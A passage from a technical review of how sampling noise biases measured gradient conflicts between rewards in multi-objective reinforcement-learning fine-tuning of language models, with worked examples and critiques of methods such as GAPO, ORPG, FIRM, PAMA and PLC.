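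In the running illustration, both objectives have a noise scale of 4,032, the batch has 512 completions, and the true cosine is −0.5. With shared completions and a noise correlation of 0.65, the plain inner product averages about 4.6 in units of the squared gradient length, because shared noise adds 5.1 to the true value of −0.5. U_12 averages −0.5 in the same units. Its typical error is about 0.1 if the noise has an effective dimension of 10,000. If the effective dimension is 100, the error is about 1, and a single batch can't determine the sign.

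### Correcting the cosine

Measuring the strength of a conflict does require the lengths of the true gradients. Two independent estimates of the same gradient provide this information, because the less noise they contain, the better they agree. The corrected cosine is

cos(ĝ_1, ĝ′_2) / √( cos(ĝ_1, ĝ′_1) · cos(ĝ_2, ĝ′_2) ).

This is Spearman's correction with measured reliabilities. In the illustration, each agreement in the denominator averages about 0.113, and the correction again turns −0.056 into −0.5. The numerator must also come from independent batches, because dividing by the agreement would magnify any shared noise.

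The division becomes unstable as the agreement approaches zero. Suppose the measured cosine is −0.056 and the two agreements happen to be equal:

| Measured agreement | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.22 |
| 0.113 | −0.50 |
| 0.05 | −1.1 |
| 0.02 | −2.8 |
| Below 0 | Meaningless |

No real cosine can be below −1, so the values of −1.1 and −2.8 are plainly wrong, but −0.22 looks perfectly reasonable.

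How often such errors occur depends on the effective dimension. When it is 10,000, the agreement typically stays between 0.10 and 0.12, and the corrected cosine is accurate to within about 0.1. When it is 100, the agreement has a typical error of 0.089 and is negative in about a tenth of measurements. In about 18 per cent of cases, exactly one of the two agreements is negative, so the square root has no real value.

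Discarding these cases and averaging the rest would bias the result. It is better to average the inner products and squared lengths, then divide once, as in U_12/√(U_11 U_22), where U_11 and U_22 apply the same formula to a single objective. Pooling completions into one larger batch helps even more. While noise dominates, a batch eight times as large reduces the error in the inner product eightfold, but averaging eight separate measurements reduces it only 2.8-fold.

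If the agreement is indistinguishable from zero, the batch contains no measurable gradient for that objective. This differs from an absence of conflict, although both produce a plain cosine near zero.

### Shuffled rewards and resampled prompts

To interpret an estimate of −0.5, we need to know what noise alone would produce. Shuffling the rewards among the completions of each prompt shows this. The shuffle keeps the texts, their scores and the distribution of rewards, but breaks the link between each completion and its reward, so the true gradients of the shuffled rewards are zero.

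Both rewards should be shuffled together, so that a completion receives both the accuracy and brevity rewards of another completion. This preserves the correlation between the rewards. Repeating the shuffle a thousand times gives a range of U_12 values centred on zero. The share of them at least as negative as the unshuffled value estimates how often noise alone would produce a value that negative.

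The same test would be misleading for the plain cosine. With a noise correlation of 0.65, the shuffled cosines centre on about 0.65. The unshuffled cosine averages less than that whether the true cosine is −0.5 or +0.5, so a low result shows only that the true cosine is less than 0.65.

The shuffles don't need new backward passes if the program keeps the inner products between the completions' score vectors. Storing 512 full score vectors for a 7-billion-parameter model is impractical, but random sketches of 65,536 numbers each, the size Wei and colleagues used, take only 134 MB in total.

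Resampling the prompts gives an approximate confidence interval for the conflict. Each resample draws P prompts with replacement from the batch, keeps all the completions for each, and recomputes U_12. The interval is the middle 95 per cent of the results over many resamples. Some prompts will appear more than once in a resample, and the calculation has to skip pairs made of two copies of the same prompt. With 64 prompts, only about one pair in 64 is of this kind, but including them would bring back the bias that U_12 removes. When noise dominates, the interval is conservative, up to 1.7 times too wide.

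### Taking the step

The most direct test is to update the model and measure how each reward changes. If a step along an estimate of g_1 lowers reward 2 on average over several independent batches, the objectives conflict for steps of that size. When run with the real optimiser, this test also captures effects that inner products omit, such as AdamW's rescaling and the curvature of the objectives.

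The rewards before and after the step must come from fresh completions, because the step raises the probability of the high-scoring completions that produced it, including those that scored well by luck. In the worked example, reusing the sampled gradients made both objectives seem to improve under MGDA, although one was getting worse.

Measuring the change in reward from a single step takes many completions. If the reward has standard deviation σ and N completions are sampled before the step and N after it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/N). Suppose a binary reward succeeds half the time and rises by 20 percentage points over 400 steps, or 0.05 percentage points per step. Detecting that per-step change at two standard errors takes 8 million completions on each side. A step 20 times as long would change the reward by about 1 percentage point, if the response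 is still linear, and would need 20,000 on each side. Using the same prompts before and after reduces these numbers somewhat, because differences in difficulty between prompts cancel.

To measure interference over many steps, researchers can start several runs from one checkpoint, some with reward 1 alone and some with both rewards, and compare the results on fresh completions. Interference over many steps is usually what matters in practice, but this comparison doesn't measure the gradients at a single point.

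### Negative cosines in nearly half of all pairs

A recent measurement shows why these checks are necessary. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *GUPO* that gradients from different prompts often conflict within a GRPO batch. There is only one reward, so each prompt serves as an objective. They drew several small batches from the same checkpoint, computed one gradient per prompt from its group of responses, and found a negative cosine in 262 of 563 pairs (46.5 per cent).

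If every sign were an independent coin flip, the expected number of negative pairs would be 281.5, with a standard deviation of 11.9. The observed number is 1.6 standard deviations lower, which would not be unusual by chance. But the pairs are not independent, because each prompt's gradient appears in several of them. For purely random gradients symmetric around zero, this overlap doesn't change the standard deviation. With real gradients, one unusual prompt can shift all of its pairs together, which makes the count more uncertain.

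The same percentage can occur without any conflict. Suppose every prompt has the same true gradient and a noise scale of 4,032, with eight responses per prompt and an effective dimension of 2,000. The cosine between two prompts averages 0.002 with a typical error of 0.022, so 46.5 per cent of pairs have a negative cosine.

Sampling more responses per prompt would show whether the negative cosines come from noise or real conflict. In this illustration, with 512 responses per prompt, the average cosine rises to 0.11 and negative pairs almost disappear, whereas real conflicts would remain. Drawing a second group of responses for the same prompts takes less compute and shows whether the same pairs are negative again. If the signs are mostly noise, they will match in about half of the pairs. The second group also shows whether two gradient estimates for the same prompt are more similar than estimates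 for different prompts.

Guo and colleagues also ran a version of the direct test, updating the model with each batch and measuring the change in negative log-likelihood on a fixed validation set. Batches with many conflicts had a lower median improvement, and some made the model worse. This is evidence that the conflict rate is informative about the update, but not necessarily about disagreement between prompts. When the noise in a batch happens to oppose the true gradient, more pairs of gradients conflict and the update makes less progress, so some association would appear even if all the prompts agreed.

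### Reliability in supervised tuning

Choi and Kim (2026), in *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, did check how reliable their gradients were. Their method, MERIT, computes one gradient for each training dataset from up to 200 examples and uses the cosines to decide which datasets to train on together. For 100 vision-language tasks, they compared gradients from smaller samples with a reference gradient from 1,000 examples:

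| Examples in the sample | Mean cosine with the reference |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.683 |
| 100 | 0.762 |
| 200 | 0.847 |
| 500 | 0.940 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 |

The last value is exactly 1, which suggests that the smaller samples are subsets of the reference sample. If so, they share some of its noise, and the cosines overstate the agreement.

The sampling model allows for this. If m of the 1,000 reference examples make up the smaller sample, the expected cosine is about

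√( (1 + ν/1000) / (1 + ν/m) ).

The cosine of 0.847 at m = 200 implies a noise scale ν of about 110 examples. At that noise scale, the gradient from 200 examples would have a cosine of about 0.80 with the true gradient, and the gradients from two independent samples of 200 would have a cosine of about 0.65 with each other. The noise scales implied by the other sample sizes vary from about 60 to 190, probably in part because the table averages over very different tasks.

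An agreement of 0.65 is high enough for a stable correction, which would change a cosine of −0.2 between two datasets to about −0.3. Two policy gradients, each estimated from 200 completions with a noise scale of 4,032, would have an agreement of only 0.05. The cosines in MERIT are therefore much more reliable estimates of the cosines between true gradients than those from reinforcement learning with the same number of samples.

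### Does the frequency of conflicts predict performance?

Even a reliable measurement of conflict is useful only if it predicts how well training works. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) examined this for image models in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*. They trained networks on the plain average of the losses, varying the learning rate and network size, and recorded the percentage of task pairs whose gradients had a negative cosine in each epoch.

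On CelebA, a set of face images with 40 attributes to classify, a very high number of gradient conflicts usually went with a poor model, as in early training. At lower levels, the number of conflicts did not correlate well with performance. Conflicts often became more frequent towards the end of training while the loss kept falling, and this did not make the final model worse. The pattern was the same with and without PCGrad.

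Noise may explain the late increase. As the true gradients shrink, sampling errors determine the signs of more cosines, which moves the share of negative ones towards one half. Royer and colleagues also found that on DomainNet, a set of images from six visual domains, the conflict rate changed more with batch size and learning rate, which affect noise, than with model size. Model size changed the conflict rate little, yet it strongly affected interference, that is, whether joint training beat separate networks.

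Conflict rates can still identify a badly matched dataset when aggregated over many batches, even if the count from a single step is not very informative. When Royer and colleagues took the median conflict rate for each pair of domains across training, a domain of quick drawings stood out, and it was also an outlier in joint-training performance.

Acting on the conflicts at every step didn't help on DomainNet. With the smaller network, average accuracy was 46.8 per cent with equal fixed weights, 48.0 per cent with tuned fixed weights, and 42.8 per cent with either PCGrad or CAGrad. PCGrad and CAGrad were not designed for several domains that share one task. On CelebA, where the tasks differ, all the methods were within about 0.2 percentage points of each other.

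### Objectives that worsen without measured conflict

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, found the opposite mismatch in language models. They trained three models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with separate rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They compared seven existing ways of combining the rewards or gradients, including fixed weights and MGDA. On some models, every method improved some objectives while neglecting or worsening others. For example, with fixed weights, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B quickly improved in conciseness and clarity at the expense of accuracy.

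The cosines between the objectives' gradients stayed mostly non-negative and moved towards zero during training. Lu and Jiang conclude that the objectives were weakly coupled and not in conflict by the usual definition.

With exact gradients and small plain gradient steps, this combination would be impossible. If no inner product ⟨g_m, g_j⟩ is negative, then

⟨g_m, Σ w_j g_j⟩ = Σ w_j ⟨g_m, g_j⟩ ≥ 0,

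so a weighted sum with non-negative weights can't worsen any objective to first order. Something else must account for the decline, such as the optimiser's rescaling, the size of the steps, a difference between training and test problems, or errors in the cosines.

The measured cosines could well be wrong. Each update used 32 prompts with 16 completions each, and all three rewards scored the same completions. Lu and Jiang report no check for noise. With the noise scale from the illustration, a noise correlation above about 0.06 would make the measured cosine positive on average even if the true cosine were −0.5.

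Their own explanation uses the rewards instead of the gradients. Let s(x, y) be the combined score of a completion, such as a weighted sum of the rewards. They consider an idealised update that multiplies the probability of each completion by e^{ηs} and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. For small η, the new probability is approximately

π(y | x) · (1 + η( s(x, y) − s̄(x) )),

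where s̄(x) is the average score for that prompt. Multiplying by reward m and adding up over all completions gives the change in its expected value:

change in J_m ≈ η · E_x( Cov( r_m, s ) ).

An objective therefore improves if completions with a high combined score also tend to have a high reward m. If they tend to have a low reward m, the objective gets worse even though the combined score rises.

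Suppose accuracy, concision and clarity have equal weights in the combined score. Suppose also that 10 per cent of completions are correct, half are concise and half are clear, but no correct completion is either concise or clear. Correct completions score 1/3, while the average score is 0.37. The covariance between accuracy and the combined score is (0.09 − 0.05 − 0.05)/3, or about −0.003, so the update reduces accuracy and favours wrong answers that are both concise and clear.

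This covariance is a kind of inner product for a model that can adjust the probability of every completion separately. A real network can't do that, because changing one completion's probability also changes those of similar texts. The covariance and the inner product of the network's gradients can therefore have different signs. Lu and Jiang prove a related condition for the gradients of a real network, but it applies to natural-gradient updates, which correct for how strongly each parameter affects the output probabilities.

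The covariance is much easier to estimate than a gradient because it only requires the rewards. It can still be misleading if the rewards are noisy, as when random variation in the judge's leniency made two opposed rewards look alike.

Their two findings are also hard to reconcile if noise dominates the gradients. The measured cosines would then be close to the correlations between the advantages. Mostly non-negative correlations would make the covariance with a weighted sum mostly positive too, so the covariance law would predict that every objective improves. The covariances they plot don't resolve this, because they come from a run of their own method on Qwen3-1.7B, where all the covariances stayed positive and accuracy did not degrade. Covariances and values of U_12 from the failed runs would show which explanation is right.

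The CTWA method raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. It gave the most balanced results of the methods compared. This supports using the covariance to choose weights, but the result doesn't depend on whether the gradients conflicted.

### Gains from acting on measured conflict

Several papers report improvements from treating gradient conflict as a problem. Guo and colleagues give less weight to prompts whose gradients are uncertain. Compared with GRPO, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 2.7 and 3.0 percentage points for two 1.5-billion-parameter models and by 1.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. They report no error estimates for their main results.

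They measure uncertainty by randomly perturbing the last layer's parameters and recomputing each prompt's gradient on the same responses. This shows how sensitive the gradient is to the parameters, but not how much it would change with new responses, which is the sampling noise discussed so far. A gradient from eight unrepresentative responses could still have very low measured uncertainty. The best setting also keeps 90 per cent of the original equal weighting, so no prompt can lose more than a tenth of its weight. The gains don't show that the conflicts were real.

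In *DaGRPO*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for conflict among responses to the same prompt. Correct and incorrect responses often share reasoning steps, which receive positive advantages in the correct responses and negative ones in the incorrect responses. Xie and colleagues consider this a cause of instability. Their method uses GPT-4o to grade each response and drops correct and incorrect responses whose grades are too close. It also adds demonstrations from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The full method reached an average accuracy of 48.8 per cent on mathematics benchmarks, 4.7 points above GRPO.

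The main gain combines the effects of both changes, and demonstrations from a stronger model could help even if they didn't reduce conflict. The filter uses grades, not measured gradients, so it doesn't test whether a measured conflict would reappear in new samples. Some of the cancellation is also desirable, because an opening shared by correct and incorrect responses can't explain why their rewards differ.

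MERIT has the best-controlled comparison of these three, although it concerns supervised tuning. It splits the datasets into groups along the main directions of disagreement between their gradients, trains a separate copy of the model on each group, and averages the copies' parameters. Choi and Kim compared this with random groups, using the same training budget and averaging. The random split acts like a shuffle test for the whole method because it removes only the information in the cosines.

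Grouping by measured conflict helped with the vision-language mixture but made almost no difference for text. On eight vision-language benchmarks, eight groups based on conflict averaged 57.0, compared with 54.5 for eight random groups and 54.3 for ordinary joint training. About half of the advantage over random groups came from one benchmark of open-ended answers, where joint training made the model's replies too short. On text-only benchmarks, four groups based on conflict averaged 58.4 and four random groups averaged 58.3. With two groups, the random split scored 0.1 higher.

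A similar control is possible in training with several rewards. Two runs would both use the real rewards in the update, but one would measure conflict from the real rewards and the other from shuffled ones. If the two runs did equally well, the benefit would have to come from something other than the measured conflict.

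## How multi-objective training of language models handles the noise

Several methods already adjust the balance between rewards while a language model trains. GAPO (Li and colleagues) rescales the gradients before applying MGDA. ORPG (Fang and colleagues) adjusts the gradients' relative lengths and projects out conflicts. *FIRM* (Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues, 2025) trains copies of one model on separate machines, called clients, and each client solves its own MGDA problem. Two other methods use advantages and need no separate gradients: PAMA, from *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025), and Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), from *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026).

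| Method | Largest model | Rewards | Basis for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAPO | Mistral-7B | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Gradients of the last layer |
| ORPG | Qwen3-4B | Helpfulness and harmlessness, or correctness and length | Gradients of all parameters |
| FIRM | TinyLlama-1.1B | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Gradients of small added adapter matrices |
| PAMA | LLaMA-2 7B | Harmlessness and length | Advantages |
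| PLC | Llama-3.1-8B | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Advantages of single tokens |

None of these methods keeps running averages of the gradients, as MoCo does, or multiplies gradients from independent batches, as MoDo and SDMGrad do. Only FIRM is designed to handle sampling noise in the weights.

### GAPO and noisy gradient lengths

GAPO divides each gradient ĝ_k by ‖ĝ_k‖^p and then runs MGDA on the results. Li and colleagues tried p = 1 and p = 2.

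With two objectives and p = 1, the MGDA step has no effect. Both rescaled gradients have length one, so with c as their cosine the usual formula gives

w_1 = (1 − c)/(2 − 2c) = 1/2

for every c below 1. GAPO then simply averages the two normalised gradients. Li and colleagues also propose a version called P-GAPO, which applies fixed preference weights to normalised gradients. With equal preferences, P-GAPO and GAPO with p = 1 are the same method.

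For p = 2, write d for the inner product ⟨ĝ_1, ĝ_2⟩. Before the cut-offs, the update is proportional to

(1 − d/‖ĝ_1‖²) ĝ_1 + (1 − d/‖ĝ_2‖²) ĝ_2.

If the gradients conflict, this is PCGrad's direction.

Noise affects both versions through the lengths. When independent noise makes the two estimates nearly orthogonal, GAPO's coefficient for ĝ_k is proportional to ‖ĝ_k‖^(p−2). Noise also accounts for most of ‖ĝ_k‖², which is then about V_k/B. Plain MGDA (p = 0) therefore weights objectives by inverse variance, p = 1 weights them by inverse standard deviation, and p = 2 weights them almost equally. The worked example, with gradients of norm 1 and 2 at 120 degrees, shows the difference. The coefficients are rescaled to sum to one:

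| Update | Weight of objective 1, exact | Weight of objective 1, noisy | Rate for objective 1, exact | Rate for objective 1, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.43 | −0.47 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.33 | −0.26 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.23 | −0.02 |
| Plain average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Rescaling reduces the damage from noise mainly by bringing the update closer to the plain average.

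The version with p = 1 has another useful property. Its expected rate for objective 1 is proportional to

1/√(1 + ν_1/B) + cos(g_1, g_2)/√(1 + ν_2/B).

If the two noise scales are equal, this is positive for any true cosine above −1 at any batch size, and the same holds for objective 2. With a true cosine of −0.5, objective 1 improves as long as 1 + ν_1/B is less than 4(1 + ν_2/B). In the worked example, 1 + ν_1/B is 41 and 4(1 + ν_2/B) is 14, so objective 1 gets worse.

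Li and colleagues trained on one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and tested on that dataset and on HH-RLHF. They scored the answers with the reward models used in training. Their comparison includes Fast RL, which adapts the weights on the rewards during training, starting from one half each:

| Method | Helpful, PKU | Harmless, PKU | Helpful, HH | Harmless, HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 12.37 | 8.54 |
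| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

GAPO did better than MGDA on all four scores, but the results have no error estimates. For p = 1, the weights are always one half, so the improvement must come from the rescaling.

P-GAPO is the only method that Li and colleagues compared with fixed reward weights. It usually did better with preferences of 0.4 and 0.6, but fixed weights did slightly better with preferences of 0.2 and 0.8. Both methods use fixed preferences, so this comparison also tests rescaling, not conflict resolution.

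When noise is heavy and the score vectors have similar lengths, ‖ĝ_k‖ is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of reward k's advantages. Dividing each reward's advantages by that standard deviation and adding the results would therefore give nearly the same update as rescaling the gradients, with a single backward pass. GDPO, a baseline used by Fang and colleagues, similarly normalises each reward's advantages before adding them. Compared with GRPO on the combined reward, it raised the average usefulness score only from 5.11 to 5.17 and the harmlessness score from 6.41 to 6.44.

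### ORPG and a turn of one degree

ORPG has separate rules for agreeing and conflicting gradients. If the measured cosine is not negative, it starts from the plain sum ĝ_1 + ĝ_2 and moves a fraction of the way, 0.25 times the cosine, towards a reference vector. In the reference, each gradient keeps its direction, but its length becomes the square root of the original length, so the longer gradient dominates less. ORPG then rescales the result to the length of the original sum.

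When gradients conflict and the objectives are equally important, the method uses PCGrad's projection. On mathematics tasks, it projects only the length gradient and leaves the correctness gradient unchanged.

ORPG recomputes the cosine and the lengths of the gradients on every minibatch, with both rewards scoring the same responses, and doesn't correct for noise. But as long as the cosine stays positive, errors in it can't change the update much. Trying different lengths and cosines shows that the rule turns the plain sum of the gradients by at most about 1.2 degrees. For example, if one gradient is four times as long as the other and the cosine is 0.5, the ratio of their contributions falls from 4 to 3.6, which has the same effect as raising the fixed weight of the shorter gradient by 11 per cent.

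Fang and colleagues nevertheless report a large effect. The following scores are averages over three test sets, with standard deviations across three training runs:

| Update | Useful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5.193 ± 0.073 | 6.695 ± 0.085 |
| Conflict projection only | 5.212 ± 0.062 | 6.710 ± 0.032 |
| Length adjustment only | 5.563 ± 0.0006 | 6.859 ± 0.001 |
| Both (ORPG) | 5.589 ± 0.0004 | 6.904 ± 0.001 |
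| CAGrad | 5.183 ± 0.002 | 6.626 ± 0.002 |

The training runs for the first two rows had no recorded conflicts, so the projection was never active and both rows show results for the plain sum. The differences of about 0.02 between them must come from chance variation between runs.

The length adjustment accounts for nearly all the improvement. This effect is surprisingly large for such a small change in direction, although small changes can compound when the model generates its own training data. Halving the maximum adjustment still gave a usefulness score of 5.48. The runs with the adjustment also varied about a hundred times less than those with the plain sum, and a one-degree change in direction does not easily explain that difference. Running the plain sum with reward weights changed by about 10 per cent would show whether the gain depends on the measured cosines.

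Projection occurred only late in training, when conflicts appeared in the runs with the length adjustment. ORPG projected 6.5 per cent of its updates on average. Adding projection to the length adjustment raised usefulness by 0.026 and harmlessness by 0.045. These gains are large relative to the variation in those two rows, but smaller than the variation between runs of the plain sum.

The consistently positive cosines don't show that helpfulness and harmlessness agree. Shared responses can produce them if the two rewards are positively correlated.

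The mathematics experiment avoids much of this problem through its choice of advantages. Fang and colleagues compare the length reward only among correct responses to the same prompt, and set the length advantage to zero for incorrect ones. Within a group, all correct responses have the same correctness advantage and their length advantages sum to zero, so the products of the two advantages also sum to zero. If all score vectors had the same norm, shared noise would add nothing to the expected inner product. But the training loss averages over tokens within each response, which tends to give short responses larger gradients. Short correct responses have positive length advantages, so some positive covariance probably remains.

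This choice of advantages also seems to explain most of the improvement in mathematics:

| Update | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per response | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the combined reward | 60.7 ± 0.5 | 1,568 | 0.513 or less |
| Plain sum | 66.0 ± 0.1 | 2,400 | 0.524 ± 0.002 |
| ORPG | 66.7 ± 0.3 | 2,554 | 0.523 ± 0.002 |

Hypervolume combines accuracy and brevity over three token limits, and higher values are better. ORPG is 6.0 points more accurate than GRPO, while the plain sum is 5.4 points more accurate than GRPO. ORPG's 0.6-point gain over the plain sum comes with longer responses, and their hypervolumes are nearly equal. In this experiment, choosing the advantages carefully mattered much more than how the gradients were combined.

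### FIRM and weights that differ between clients

FIRM gives the most direct evidence of noise in MGDA weights during language-model training. In its main experiment, eight clients start each round with the same model, the same reward models and randomly assigned prompts. Each client samples batches of 16, estimates both gradients with PPO, solves for its own MGDA weights and updates its copy of the model. A server then averages the copies. Because the clients start each round with the same model, differences between their first MGDA weights in that round come from sampling.

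Nourzad and colleagues found that these differences can make the clients' updates diverge, a problem they call multi-objective disagreement drift. In a test with two clients, the weights from plain MGDA fluctuated erratically and drifted apart. The plotted weights are running averages, so the raw weights must have varied even more.

If two objectives have equally strong independent noise in n effective dimensions, each weight typically deviates from one half by about 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 for n = 100 and 0.16 for n = 10. Large swings in the weights would therefore suggest that a few directions or unusual responses dominate the noise, which is plausible with batches of 16. The covariance term could then also be substantial.

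FIRM's remedy is to add a penalty on unequal weights:

minimise over w: ‖Σ w_k ĝ_k‖² + (β/2) Σ w_k².

The penalty is smallest when all weights are equal. Nourzad and colleagues prove that the distance between two clients' weights is at most a constant times the largest difference between their gradients, divided by β.

In practice, they first divide the Gram matrix by its average diagonal entry, so that a given β has the same effect whatever the gradients' lengths. Let D be the squared distance between the two gradient estimates after this rescaling. The penalty then moves the uncut weight a fraction β/(D + β) of the way towards one half, and it reduces small random fluctuations to about D/(D + β) of their former size. In the worked example, this gives:

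| β | Weight of objective 1 | Rate for objective 1 | Remaining fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | −0.47 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | −0.46 | 98% |
| 2 | 0.38 | −0.24 | 51% |
| 20 | 0.48 | −0.04 | 9% |

The penalty reduces variance but biases the weights towards equality. This bias is known in advance, whereas the bias from noise depends on variances that training code does not usually measure. In the example, the two biases partly cancel. With exact gradients, β = 2 would lower the weight from its correct value of 0.71 to 0.63.

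Nourzad and colleagues used β = 0.01 in their main experiments and 0.05 in the two-client test. Such small values barely change the weights when the gradients are nearly orthogonal. With β = 0.05, a weight moves at least halfway to one half only if D is at most 0.05, which requires the two estimates to have a cosine of at least 0.975 and nearly equal lengths. But when the estimates are that similar, even large changes in the weights hardly affect the update.

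It is therefore unclear why the penalty made such a difference in the two-client test. Without it, harmlessness stayed low and helpfulness levelled off at about 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. With β = 0.05, both rewards were better. The comparison has no error estimates, so the difference may be due to chance variation between training runs.

Averaging the updates of eight clients reduces noise but does not remove the bias in the weights either, because each client still computes its weights from 16 responses. Nourzad and colleagues also tested a version in which the server receives all the gradients and computes one set of weights for all clients. That version can use eight times as many responses for the weights, yet FIRM achieved higher helpfulness and similar harmlessness. They suggest that the server's weights become outdated between rounds, which could hide any benefit from better estimates.

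Their convergence theorem has the same limitation as other stationarity results. For M objectives, K local steps, learning rate α and batch size B, the disagreement term is of order

αK√(M³)/(β√B).

Increasing β reduces this term, but adding clients does not. As β grows without limit, the term disappears and the method becomes scalarisation with equal weights. The theorem therefore can't show that adaptive weights are worthwhile, and the main experiments do not include fixed weights.

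FIRM can also include user preferences p_k by replacing the penalty with Σ w_k²/p_k. For example, with preferences of 0.8 and 0.2 and two orthogonal gradients of equal length, the weights after the rescaling are 0.73 and 0.27. These are close to fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2 because the penalty contributes more than the gradients in this example.

### PAMA: replacing gradients with advantages

For a single completion, the estimated gradient of objective k is A_k s. The gradients of all objectives are multiples of the same score vector s, so

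‖Σ w_k A_k s‖² = (Σ w_k A_k)² ‖s‖².

He and Maghsudi avoid computing separate gradients by choosing weights that depend only on the advantages. These weights minimise an upper bound on the length of the combined gradient, in which the scores no longer affect the choice of weights. Their derivation of this bound leaves out the average over samples.

With a batch size of one, MGDA weights the advantages of each completion separately. If some are positive and others negative, the weights make their average zero, so the completion has no effect. If they all have the same sign, the one closest to zero gets all the weight. Reaching a zero average for every completion does not make the true expected rewards Pareto stationary.

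PAMA also sets negative advantages to zero before combining them, so only completions that are better than expected on every reward affect the update. In the earlier example with four completions, only the fourth, which was both helpful and brief, would contribute. The model would learn nothing from the third, which failed on both rewards.

PAMA's shortcut removes one source of bias because it has no Gram matrix in which the squared noise of the score vectors could accumulate. The gradient of the combined objective still comes from sampled scores and is as noisy as other policy gradients.

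Discarding negative advantages can make the gradient much noisier. Consider a single reward that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, with p as the baseline. A success has advantage 1 − p and a failure −p. If only successes count, the expected gradient shrinks from g to (1 − p)g. The average squared advantage falls from p(1 − p) to p(1 − p)². When noise dominates and score lengths are similar, the noise scale therefore increases by a factor of

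1/(1 − p).

This doubles the noise scale for a reward earned half the time. It multiplies the noise scale by 100 for a safety reward that 99 per cent of completions earn, because the rare harmful completions provided most of the information.

He and Maghsudi compared PAMA with fixed reward weights and with MGDA-UB. Their MGDA-UB baseline also computes its weights from advantages but keeps the negative ones, so its poor results are not evidence about MGDA with full gradients. The average test rewards were:

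| Model and reward | Fixed weights | MGDA-UB | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sentiment | 1.62 | 1.47 | 2.32 |
| GPT-2, length | 1.23 | 1.19 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, harmlessness | −0.13 | −0.28 | 0.44 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, length | 5.35 | 9.08 | 3.14 |

In the GPT-2 experiments, which used eight random seeds, PAMA scored best on both rewards. In the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, which used one seed, PAMA had the best harmlessness score but the lowest length reward, so it made a different trade-off between the objectives. The comparison also lacks a run that differs from PAMA only in using fixed weights, so dropping negative advantages could explain part of the difference.

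The main argument for PAMA is that it reduces computation. He and Maghsudi consider it infeasible to compute the Gram matrix for ten objectives and 10 billion parameters, which they estimate takes about 10¹² operations. A modern accelerator can do that many in well under a second, and the backward passes that produce the gradients take far more computation. Computing separate gradients is demanding but feasible for two rewards and a 4-billion-parameter model. Fang and colleagues did this for all parameters on eight H200 GPUs, and a training step took 789 seconds on average, including 474 for the model update and 211 for generating responses.

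### PLC and noise in token advantages

PLC starts from fixed preference weights. If a token has a negative advantage for objective k but a positive weighted advantage for the other objectives, PLC multiplies the negative advantage by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor gets smaller as the weighted advantage for the other objectives gets larger. PLC then adds up the advantages and computes one ordinary PPO gradient.

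Tan and colleagues intend PLC to help training leave points where improving one objective would worsen another. To do this, PLC deliberately allows an objective to get worse temporarily, which MGDA tries to prevent.

PLC avoids noise in the Gram matrix, but it scales advantages by factors that depend on their noisy estimates. Suppose two objectives each have a weight of 0.5, and their advantages for a token are 1 and −1. Fixed weights would give a combined advantage of zero. At a temperature of 1, PLC multiplies the negative advantage by 0.54, which raises the combined advantage to 0.23. Swapping the two advantages gives the same result, so PLC makes the token more likely either way.

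If these advantages were pure noise, the four equally likely sign combinations would give an average combined advantage of 0.12. Doubling the noise would raise the average to 0.38. Raising every token's advantage by the same amount would not bias the policy gradient, but an increase that depends on the noise would favour tokens whose advantages the critic estimates poorly.

Tan and colleagues report that PLC outperformed GAPO on Llama-3.1-8B, with an AI judge giving PLC 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, compared with 5.18 and 8.87 for GAPO. The reported standard deviations measure variation between test responses, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated. The listed baselines also omit PPO with the same fixed weights and no weakening of negative advantages, which would be the most informative comparison.

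### Training on fixed preference data

Some multi-objective methods avoid sampling during training by using existing pairs of responses in which the better one is labelled, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *MGDA-Decoupled* belongs to this line of work.

With a fixed dataset, the noise comes from the choice of pairs in each batch. A larger batch needs more computation but no new text, and double sampling needs only a second set of stored pairs. In principle, processing the whole dataset would give the exact gradient of the training loss. MoCo+'s correction for lag is also simpler, because it needs no importance weights when the data don't depend on the model.

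MGDA's weights are still biased if they come from small batches, and the problem of shared samples remains when several objectives label the same pairs. At the start of DPO training, the model and its reference copy are identical, so every pair has the same coefficient in the gradient. For each pair, every objective then adds the same difference between two score vectors, with a sign that depends on which response it prefers.

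If the differences for separate pairs are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between two objectives' gradients equals the share of pairs on which their labels agree minus the share on which they disagree. With 70 per cent agreement, the cosine on a small batch would be about 0.4, whatever it is on the full dataset. The two noisy gradients have nearly the same length, so MGDA's weights would be close to one half each. The noise therefore gives neither objective a larger weight at first, but it still obscures the correct weights.

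Even an exact gradient on fixed data reflects only the stored responses. As training changes what the model writes, two objectives may come to conflict on its new responses without conflicting on the stored ones. Computing the gradient exactly also would not correct wrong labels in the data.

### Fixed weights or measured weights

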